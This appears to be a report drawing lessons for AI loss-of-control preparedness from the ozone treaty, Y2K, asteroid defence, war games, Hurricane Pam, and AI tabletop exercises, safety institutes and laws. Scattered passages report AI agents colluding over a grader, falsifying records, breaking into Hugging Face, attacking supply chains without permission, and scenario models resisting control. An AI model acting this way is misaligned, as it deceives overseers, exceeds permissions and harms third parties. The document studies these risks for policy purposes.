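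Economic interests helped the treaty in some countries and hindered it in others. European governments resisted controls, and Benedick's team once found an official European negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of a French chemical company. American companies accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, before formal negotiations began. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. Substitutes then arrived sooner and cost less than predicted, largely because the treaty had guaranteed a market for them. AT&T, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with a product made from citrus fruit.

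The treaty is still working. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes this to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency.

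### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, which meant many machines would read 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in the 1970s. Few organisations paid attention until the 1990s, when Peter de Jager, a consultant in Canada, publicised the problem in an article, "Doomsday 2000". A widely quoted estimate by the consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion.

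When the date came, very little broke. There were some real failures, such as in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But power stations, banks and airlines kept running almost everywhere, and people began to ask whether the work had been necessary.

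Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. Engineers who had done the repairs replied that they had found and fixed many serious faults, and that the less prepared countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had corrected. The sceptics are probably right about minor systems, which owners could have repaired after they failed. Their comparison is much weaker for large banks, because nearly all of them did the repairs, leaving hardly any others to compare them with.

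The year 2000 problem was a familiar kind of threat. Programmers had dealt with date errors for decades, and several years before 2000 some shops' machines were already rejecting cards that expired that year. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward to see what happened. They knew the exact day the main trouble would start, whereas nobody knows when people might lose control of AI.

### Asteroids

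By 1980 scientists had good evidence that an asteroid had helped to kill off the dinosaurs. In 1992 a group of astronomers proposed a systematic search for objects that might hit the Earth, but it received little funding. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. Politicians took more interest after that. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached the target a few years late.

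Smaller asteroids could still destroy a city or a region. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. When the deadline passed, astronomers had found fewer than half, and NASA did not plan to launch the space telescope designed for this search until at least 2027. Asteroids are one of Muehlhauser's examples of reasons for hope, but they only partly support it, because governments dealt with the largest ones after seeing a collision on another planet and then treated the rest as less urgent.

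In September 2022 NASA tested a defence against asteroids before anybody needed it, by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The mission cost a little over $300 million. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, far more than the minimum NASA had set for success.

The warning system was tested after astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. By 18 February 2025 they put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, the chance had fallen almost to zero. A rise followed by a sharp fall is normal. Early measurements leave a wide band of possible paths, and the Earth takes up a tiny part of it. Better measurements narrow the band, so the Earth takes up a larger share and the probability rises until the band no longer includes the Earth. An asteroid with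 a 3% chance of hitting has a 97% chance of missing, so the later fall was no evidence that the astronomers had been wrong to raise the alarm.

Astronomers could be this precise because gravity is predictable and they had a record of earlier impacts, including craters and the 1908 explosion that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska. No AI researcher can calculate a comparable figure for a model that does not yet exist.

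### Predicting the next invasive species

Conservationists also try to identify invaders before they arrive, a practice called horizon scanning. In 2013 a panel of experts considered 591 species that were not yet established in Great Britain and judged that 93 posed at least a medium risk of arriving, spreading and harming native wildlife. They unanimously ranked the quagga mussel first. This small shellfish from the rivers around the Black Sea clogs pipes, smothers native mussels and filters out the plankton that other animals eat.

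The panel published its ranking in 2014. That autumn, ecologists found quagga mussels in a river just west of London. The Asian hornet, also on the list, turned up in 2016. Some of the 93 listed species were bound to arrive, but picking the quagga mussel as the greatest danger was impressive.

The mussel had already invaded the Netherlands and the North American Great Lakes, and the experts predicted that it would do the same in Britain. The forecast did not keep the mussel out, because mussels travel on boats and equipment and are almost impossible to remove once they have settled. The forecast was more useful against the hornet, because inspectors and beekeepers knew what to look for and could destroy nests as they found them. They found 72 nests in 2023. The forecast solved the problem of recognition, which left Britain at level 3 on the ecologists' scale for the mussel.

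### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them.

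In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and single-celled predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to do so. People, animals and plants could all be literally naive at level 1, unable to recognise the threat, even though some people had foreseen it. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, and the group thought that success was at least ten years away.

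Scientists asked laboratories and funders not to make or fund living mirror cells, but to allow work on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. Researchers continued the discussion in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They disagreed about where to draw the line, because some of the tools for making mirror molecules would also help make mirror cells. At the end of 2025, no one had made a mirror bacterium, and there was no binding international ban.

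The warning about mirror bacteria came at a much earlier stage of research than Asilomar did, and no accident prompted it. It has also been easy to heed so far, since nobody makes money from mirror bacteria. If scientists continue to refrain from making them, they may never learn whether the danger was real.

### What made early action possible

Self-imposed restraint of this kind is rare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resembled AI development. Self-governance was more likely when the risk was easy to see, the field was small, respected scientists supported it, and the government looked ready to step in. Restraint in AI now has a good deal of support from respected scientists, and governments have begun to write laws on advanced models, but the field is no longer small.

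The cases above also had some practical advantages in common, though no case had all of them.

| Case | Cost of acting | Who had to act | Way to measure the danger | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A seven-month pause, then stricter laboratories | A small field with one main American funder | Poor at first | Weakened bacteria |
| Ozone | Lower than predicted | A few large producers and their governments | Chlorine and ozone levels | New chemicals and processes |
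| Year 2000 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Almost every owner of a computer system | Setting clocks forward | Corrected software |
| Asteroids | Hundreds of millions of dollars for one test | Mainly one space agency | Tracking orbits | None needed |
| Mirror bacteria | Giving up a distant research goal | A few laboratories | Indirect evidence only | Mirror molecules without living cells |

The Year 2000 repairs were expensive and involved millions of people, but each owner benefited from fixing their own machines, whatever anyone else did.

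Some AI precautions require far more sacrifice than others. Cutting test agents off from the internet requires little, but a company that holds back a profitable model gives up revenue and may lose its lead. Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle disputes involving strong economic interests. He thought the first succeeded partly because it finished before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could develop, but in AI such opposition already exists.

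The number of actors looks more favourable, because only a few companies have enough computing power to train the most capable models, but those companies are rivals. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, argued that a country might speed up because it knew its rival was going slowly. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, was more hopeful, since nobody profits if AI kills everyone. Her argument should persuade developers who believe in the danger, but a single developer who doesn't may be enough to cause the disaster.

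Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and patented it in 1934. By 1936 he had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts, a research group. He later convinced many colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. This effort largely ended in 1939, when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that splitting atoms release. Its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises another case study by Grace. Szilárd's campaign probably slowed the German project a little, but that project was far behind for other reasons.

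A more serious weakness is that researchers can measure what an AI system is able to do, but have no equivalent of parts per billion for how likely it is to turn against its operators. The agents in July 2026 were trying to falsify the records that investigators would use to judge them. Even a good measure may give little warning if the danger has a threshold, as chlorine over Antarctica did.

Highly autonomous AI also has no obvious substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas cooled it. For many jobs, a narrower AI system, or one that asks permission before it acts, would do well enough. But many buyers of AI agents want a system that can work for days without supervision, and that same ability makes loss of control possible.

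## Rehearsing a crisis that has never happened

NASA could test its asteroid defence by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid that threatened nobody, but no government can safely practise losing control of an AI system, so officials have to prepare with invented events. In scenario planning, they prepare for several detailed futures instead of one forecast. In a tabletop exercise, they sit in a room and play their roles in an invented crisis. Both methods try to give people some experience of a threat before it arrives, as trainers do when they show a marsupial a stuffed fox. That training has seldom worked for long, and human rehearsals have a mixed record.

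### How the two methods work

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a typical piece of scenario planning. The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It first chose five things that would strongly affect the future of AI and that nobody could predict well, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. For each, it defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other, discarded the combinations that made no sense, and drew up a shortlist of 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the office turned each into a detailed story.

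For the new set, published in June 2026, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the stories. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform experts at almost every mental task from 2029. Hidden goals picked up during training lead them to resist control and seek influence, and they have significant control over critical systems.

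The office does not estimate how likely any of the five futures is. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy and ask how it would fare in each future. A policy that works only in Slow Burn depends on progress being slow. The aim is to change officials' beliefs first, by making them take several futures seriously, and then their plans. Departments across government have used the first set, which is evidence that they want such scenarios but doesn't show that the scenarios improve policy.

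The organisers of a tabletop exercise first decide what they want to find out, such as whether two ministries agree on which of them is in charge. They write a crisis scenario, give everyone a role and describe the opening events. The players discuss what they would do, then a facilitator gives them fresh news, usually bad, and they decide again. Afterwards they review what went wrong, and somebody lists what to fix. The exercise can expose gaps in a plan, and it introduces people who may have to work together in a real crisis. It is cheap because nobody moves any real equipment, but for the same reason it cannot reveal equipment faults, such as a backup generator that doesn't start.

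### Whether imagining a crisis improves judgement

Describing an event in detail tends to make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, presumably because the invasion gave a reason for the suspension.

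In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, described a related problem. After he asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of particular countries, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more prone to this because they could imagine almost anything happening.

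Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable but may make it more convincing. Readers of a story as detailed as *AI 2027* should probably lower their estimate of how likely that exact sequence of events is. The Government Office for Science leaves probabilities out of its scenarios, which avoids stating a wrong number, but readers can still form one themselves.

Acting out a crisis can help people predict its outcome better than reading about it does. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as a pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Those who only read the descriptions predicted the outcome correctly about a third of the time, hardly better than guessing. When groups played the parties and argued with each other, their decisions matched the real ones about six times in ten. Most of the players were students, so the method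 seems to work without experts.

Role-playing a crisis requires players who can put themselves in the other side's position, which is hard when the other side is an AI. A student can imagine being a union leader, but probably no one playing an AI agent in June 2026 would have given up a passing score so that fellow agents could study the grader, as some of OpenAI's agents did a few weeks later.

There is less evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants in health emergency exercises generally reported learning something and feeling more confident, and that the exercises often exposed gaps in plans. But few of the studies followed an organisation into a later emergency. Because researchers can't assign disasters at random, they can usually only compare a rehearsal with the event that came after it.

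### War games against Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought imaginary campaigns under detailed rules. Each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a war with Japan, according to the Hoover Institution. The rules contained the college's best estimates of what each side's ships and aircraft could do, and the staff revised them after the fleet's exercises at sea.

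Chester Nimitz, a former student, commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In a 1960 lecture at the college, he said so many people had rehearsed the war there that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". A fuller version of the quotation, in Navy Matters' *war games* (2013), makes an exception for the kamikaze, Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. Even with that exception he was exaggerating, since he got his command because the attack on Pearl Harbor had caught the fleet unprepared.

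In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) makes a more careful case for the games, based on all the surviving records from the college's senior course. The players lost aircraft so quickly that the navy set up programmes before the war to train enough pilots. Japan did not, and its naval air power collapsed once its experienced pilots were dead. In the games, bombs also repeatedly disabled carriers' flight decks. The players at first assumed that only a shipyard could repair a deck, but the navy later developed decks that could be repaired quickly. Without them, Friedman argues, the United States would have had no working carriers in the Pacific at crucial times in 1942 and 1943.

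Planners concluded from a 1933 game that a fleet crossing the Pacific would fail unless it captured bases on the way. They changed their strategy, and the Marines began to prepare for landings on defended islands. The games had therefore changed beliefs, plans and equipment years before the war.

The war games' share of the credit is less certain. Friedman points out that the British and Japanese navies also had excellent officers but did not make the same changes. However, those navies differed from the American one in many other ways, and Japan held war games too. Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval airman whose memoirs historians treat with some caution, described a rehearsal for the 1942 attack on Midway. An umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge overruled him and saved one, and the other came back for the next phase of the game. Changing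 the result left the rehearsal of little use as a warning. A month later, American aircraft sank all four carriers in the real attack.

The American games also missed a good deal. They never included a large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, although that became one of the most damaging parts of the real war. Exercises at sea failed to reveal faults in the torpedoes, as Brent Powers notes in the International Journal of Naval History. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal*, the surface fleet had trained almost entirely for long-range gunnery battles in the central Pacific and did badly when it had to fight at night off Guadalcanal.

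The Hoover Institution regards Nimitz's remark as part of a myth about the games. Navy leaders in Washington often ignored the games, which in the institution's view mattered mainly because they trained a generation of officers to question assumptions and think about new weapons. Much of Friedman's evidence fits this view. The college lost influence after 1934, and the navy's building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships over carriers. But by the time the United States entered the war, all but one of the navy's admirals had graduated from the college.

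The college had advantages that nobody rehearsing an AI crisis has matched. It prepared for the same opponent year after year, could check its rules against real ships, and taught the people who later made the decisions. An enemy navy is also a familiar kind of threat. Aircraft were new, but both sides had them, so the players could learn about the enemy's by flying their own.

### Hurricane Pam

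New Orleans lies largely below sea level, and emergency planners had long feared that a big, slow hurricane would flood it. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. State officials began work on a plan the next year and asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000. They did not get enough to hold an exercise until 2004, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina.

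Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise, but the deadline attached to the money left no time for that, so they decided to hold the exercise first and build the plan from it. FEMA thought the proposal was too expensive. State officials cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, partly because earlier studies had covered that.

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary agencies spent eight days planning for an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, New Orleans flooded, 67,000 people died, hospitals lost power, and 200,000 to 300,000 people needed evacuation after the storm had passed. The participants planned how to search for survivors, shelter them and treat the injured, and within weeks a contractor had turned their notes into a 120-page draft.

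Then progress stalled. FEMA postponed a follow-up meeting in September because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Planners finally met to discuss transport in late July 2005 and reported that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. They agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. The city's emergency chief told them he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government followed through. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina hit.

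The rehearsal still helped. FEMA staff consulted the Pam plan constantly, and rescue crews used its method of taking people from flooded houses to the nearest high ground, where others would pick them up and take them to medical centres. Crews rescued thousands of people this way, but nobody had arranged the buses to take them to the centres, so many waited for days on the high ground without food or water.

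Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, far below the 67,000 in the scenario, partly because most residents left before the storm. But the scenario was right about nearly all the problems that responders would face, which was more useful for planning than an accurate death toll would have been.

A House of Representatives Select Committee concluded that the exercise reflected an awareness of the danger at every level of government. Officials had found the weak point in July and had a month to fix it. The problem was at least partly within their power to solve, since a city can hire bus drivers. An exercise can identify what needs fixing, but someone with a budget still has to do the work.

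### How planners choose what to rehearse

While Louisiana was struggling to pay for a meeting, the US Department of Homeland Security was working from a list of 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the department's reasons. The department left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, and some other emergencies because the government thought it already had well-tested responses to them. Officials were also less worried about natural disasters because they had so much experience and data on them. They chose scenarios by consequence rather than probability because nobody could say how likely most of the attacks were.

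Each of these reasons is sensible, and together they produced a list dominated by the kind of disaster the country had just suffered. The department's agencies also gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years for preparedness, mainly against terrorism. Some local officials told the auditors that this emphasis was too strong and looked for equipment they could also use in ordinary emergencies. The auditors' report is dated July 2005, seven weeks before Katrina.

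The list did less harm to training goals than to budgets. From the 15 scenarios, the department derived more than 1,600 tasks, identified about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue. The auditors found that 30 of the 36 were also useful in natural and accidental disasters. A rescue team needs much the same skills whether a bomb or an earthquake has brought down a building. Nearly all the difference lay in prevention, since arrests can prevent a terrorist attack but not a hurricane.

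British planners rehearsed for a familiar danger, a pandemic, but for the wrong kind. In 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, then the top threat on the risk register, rather than a disease that spread like COVID-19.

### Rehearsals for an AI crisis

Organisers of AI exercises face the same choice with no past disaster to guide them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

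The crisis involved an imaginary AI model called FlowGPT, which the players' government had funded and publicly backed. Criminals were using it for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, with equivalent abilities and few safeguards. The cabinet could still put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that would no longer stop the attacks.

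The players struggled early on to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or just a bad period for cybercrime. Acting against FlowGPT was awkward because they would have to admit their own failure and damage a company the country had invested in. They also could not tell how dangerous the model was, since they had no way to test it and had to trust the developer's account. Nobody had a list of which power stations, hospitals or government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They disagreed over whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

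Participants wanted governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis, hire people who can evaluate models independently, and set up channels for getting information from developers. They also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning. A government could act on most of these lessons within a year or two, but they concern misuse by criminals, not an AI system acting on its own. The exercises rehearsed a much larger version of a familiar problem, since police know a good deal about criminals and their motives, and FlowGPT did what its users wanted.

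RAND published the report on 1 July 2026. A week later, agents at OpenAI set up the message board that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Some American exercises had come closer to that kind of event. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which players advised the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players did not know at first who was responsible. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI acting alone, so their main concern became finding out who it was. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario described, which would put them at level 3 in the ecologists' terms.

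Their worry about finding the culprit looks well founded. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had broken into another company. In a larger attack, a government might have spent that week preparing to retaliate against the wrong country.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for this, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every possibility.

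### Planning for capabilities instead of events

Huang's doubt applies to any plan built around one imagined crisis. Capability-based planning can avoid this problem by starting from what a government would need to be able to do. Planners compare many scenarios and invest first in the abilities that recur across them. The Department of Homeland Security used this method to identify its 36 capabilities, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI in August 2026.

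The team began with four types of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. To avoid a list dominated by one fear, they varied three features within each type. For loss of control, the features were whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. With two values each, the three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for scenarios to fit them. The resulting library has 28 scenarios.

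They also listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores how effective the capability would be (*E*) and how much harm using it would do (*X*), each from 1 to 3.

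A cautious government might use these ratings to find "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many futures and rarely backfire. A capability's no-regret score is the share of scenarios in which it is needed, *E* ≥ 2, and *X* ≤ 2. Officials who disagree about how likely a crisis is can still agree to build no-regret capabilities.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of combining the ratings. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions could do so in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use could do so in 32%, more than any other capability.

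Loss of control looked hardest to prepare for. In 62% of the ratings for those scenarios, the government would need a capability it could not improvise, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 (0.9¹²).

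Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". Katrina suggests that this is not true of ordinary disasters, since half of a rescue plan saved thousands of people. It may be closer to the truth for loss of control of an AI. A government that shuts down nine of the ten data centres running a dangerous system may still fail to contain it if the tenth can send out new copies.

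The figure of 12 is also less certain than it looks. Each capability had at most two ratings, all from the research team, and no government has ever tried most of these measures. The team chose the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination. It also counted a capability as necessary if other measures essential to the response depended on it, which makes a long list of necessary capabilities more likely. But the 52 unrated capabilities probably include more necessary ones.

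Capability-based planning still requires imagination, because somebody has to write the scenarios, and a different team would write different ones. But it makes a wrong guess less harmful. Planners who had never thought of agents conspiring over a test score could still have listed the power to cut agents off from the internet.

The method has other gaps, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. It identifies what a government would need, but not what it already has or when to start building. Each rater would have to make 1,820 assessments to cover all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios, so the team suggests that AI models might share the work once somebody has checked their ratings against those of experts. Even a finished list does not guarantee readiness. In 2008, three years after the Department of Homeland Security published its target capabilities, GAO found that the department had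 still not completed an inventory of what the federal government could do in an emergency.

The team thinks *AI Scenarios 2030* has the opposite weakness. It describes whole worlds in detail but does not work out what a government would need to be able to do in them. The two could be used together, since by the team's rough assessment each of its crises could happen in at least two of the five official futures, although most suit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

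Britain could do this work through its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and among foreign regulators. They found no British body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

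## AI safety institutes and rules written ahead of disaster

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023, before any AI system had caused a disaster. The institute is responsible for finding out what AI models can do, though there may be no British body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require. The government was plainer than most about setting up an organisation to provide foresight. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute's aim as making sure that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress in AI.

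In June 2023 the UK's technology department employed one AI researcher, and by the following May its AI safety institute had more than 30 technical researchers, the institute's chair wrote in AISI (2024). By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. More money is coming. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists £500 million from the latest Budget and £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the new money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is hard to say how much of it the institute will get.

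Ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute still works on loss of control. The House of Lords Library, a research service for Parliament, describes one team that designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control and another that funds research on making them do what people intend.

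The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain, but with far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. An international network of such bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI. The British body, the American body and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names, but testing continues. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could hack.

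AISI has no power over the companies whose models it tests. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government had said in January 2025 that it intended to give the institute a basis in law. A year later, according to the House of Lords Library, Britain still had no legislation specific to AI.

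### From model access to published finding

A pre-deployment test examines a model before its developer releases it. AISI needs the developer's agreement to run one, because only the developer has the model at that stage. Testers usually get a nearly finished version, sometimes with safety filters switched off so that they can measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best available.

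The testers then give the model tasks. To test hacking ability, they may put an AI agent into a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and ask it to find a protected piece of data. They repeat the task many times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. They also limit the computing power for each run. AISI has shown that raising this limit changes the result, so a test with a low limit can miss a dangerous ability. The testers then check the transcripts to see how the agent got its answers, since it may have cheated. Finally, they compare the model with earlier ones, share the results with the developer and publish a summary.

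The British and American institutes went through these steps together in late 2024 with o1, a model from OpenAI. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models they tried. The institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released the full model on 5 December, but published their findings on 18 December.

Outside testers often get limited access, little technical information and little time, so they may overlook a dangerous ability or overestimate one. Even a thorough test shows only what a model did under the conditions the testers thought to set up.

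If a test result is bad, an institute can tell the developer, who may add safeguards or delay the release. It can also brief ministers and publish the result. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than the company's earlier models did. The institute had no power under British law to require changes to the model.

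The institute can also lose its access to new models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in June 2026 in which a minister boasted that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. In September, according to reports summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. American officials had reportedly withdrawn the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). For about two weeks, another government's request may have been enough to keep Britain's specialist institute from examining new models early.

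American officials have no formal veto either. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that an order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government review before release, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Yet a speaker in the same Lords debate said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen. If that is right, a determined government can cut off access within hours, whatever its testing body is allowed to do. But such an order wouldn't help against a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems.

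### Rules for developers

The leading developers wrote rules for themselves before legislatures regulated them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company defines levels of dangerous ability and tests its new models against them. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company is supposed to hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. The company therefore decides how it will respond to an ability before any of its models has it.

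Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. In the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. This may well be correct, but anyone could have made the same argument in 2023, when a pause was a remote prospect and promising one demanded little of the company. Mengesha identifies a similar provision, which lets Anthropic lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a danger level without them, and classes it as a relaxation of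 commitments.

Three laws now require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a public authority and to describe in writing how they manage the largest risks, and a company can't change these requirements on its own.

| Law | Adopted | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duty on the most capable general-purpose models) | 2024 | Duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
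| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law changed the most before it was signed. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to drop the ban, reduce the fines and bring the text closer to California's. California's law was a milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses but left the reporting duty for advanced models unchanged. The two state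 laws also face federal opposition, since President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

The fines are small for companies of this size. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning $1 million in less than half an hour. The definitions may matter more. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, but agents had falsified records of what they were doing, and lawyers could argue at length about whether it was a critical safety incident.

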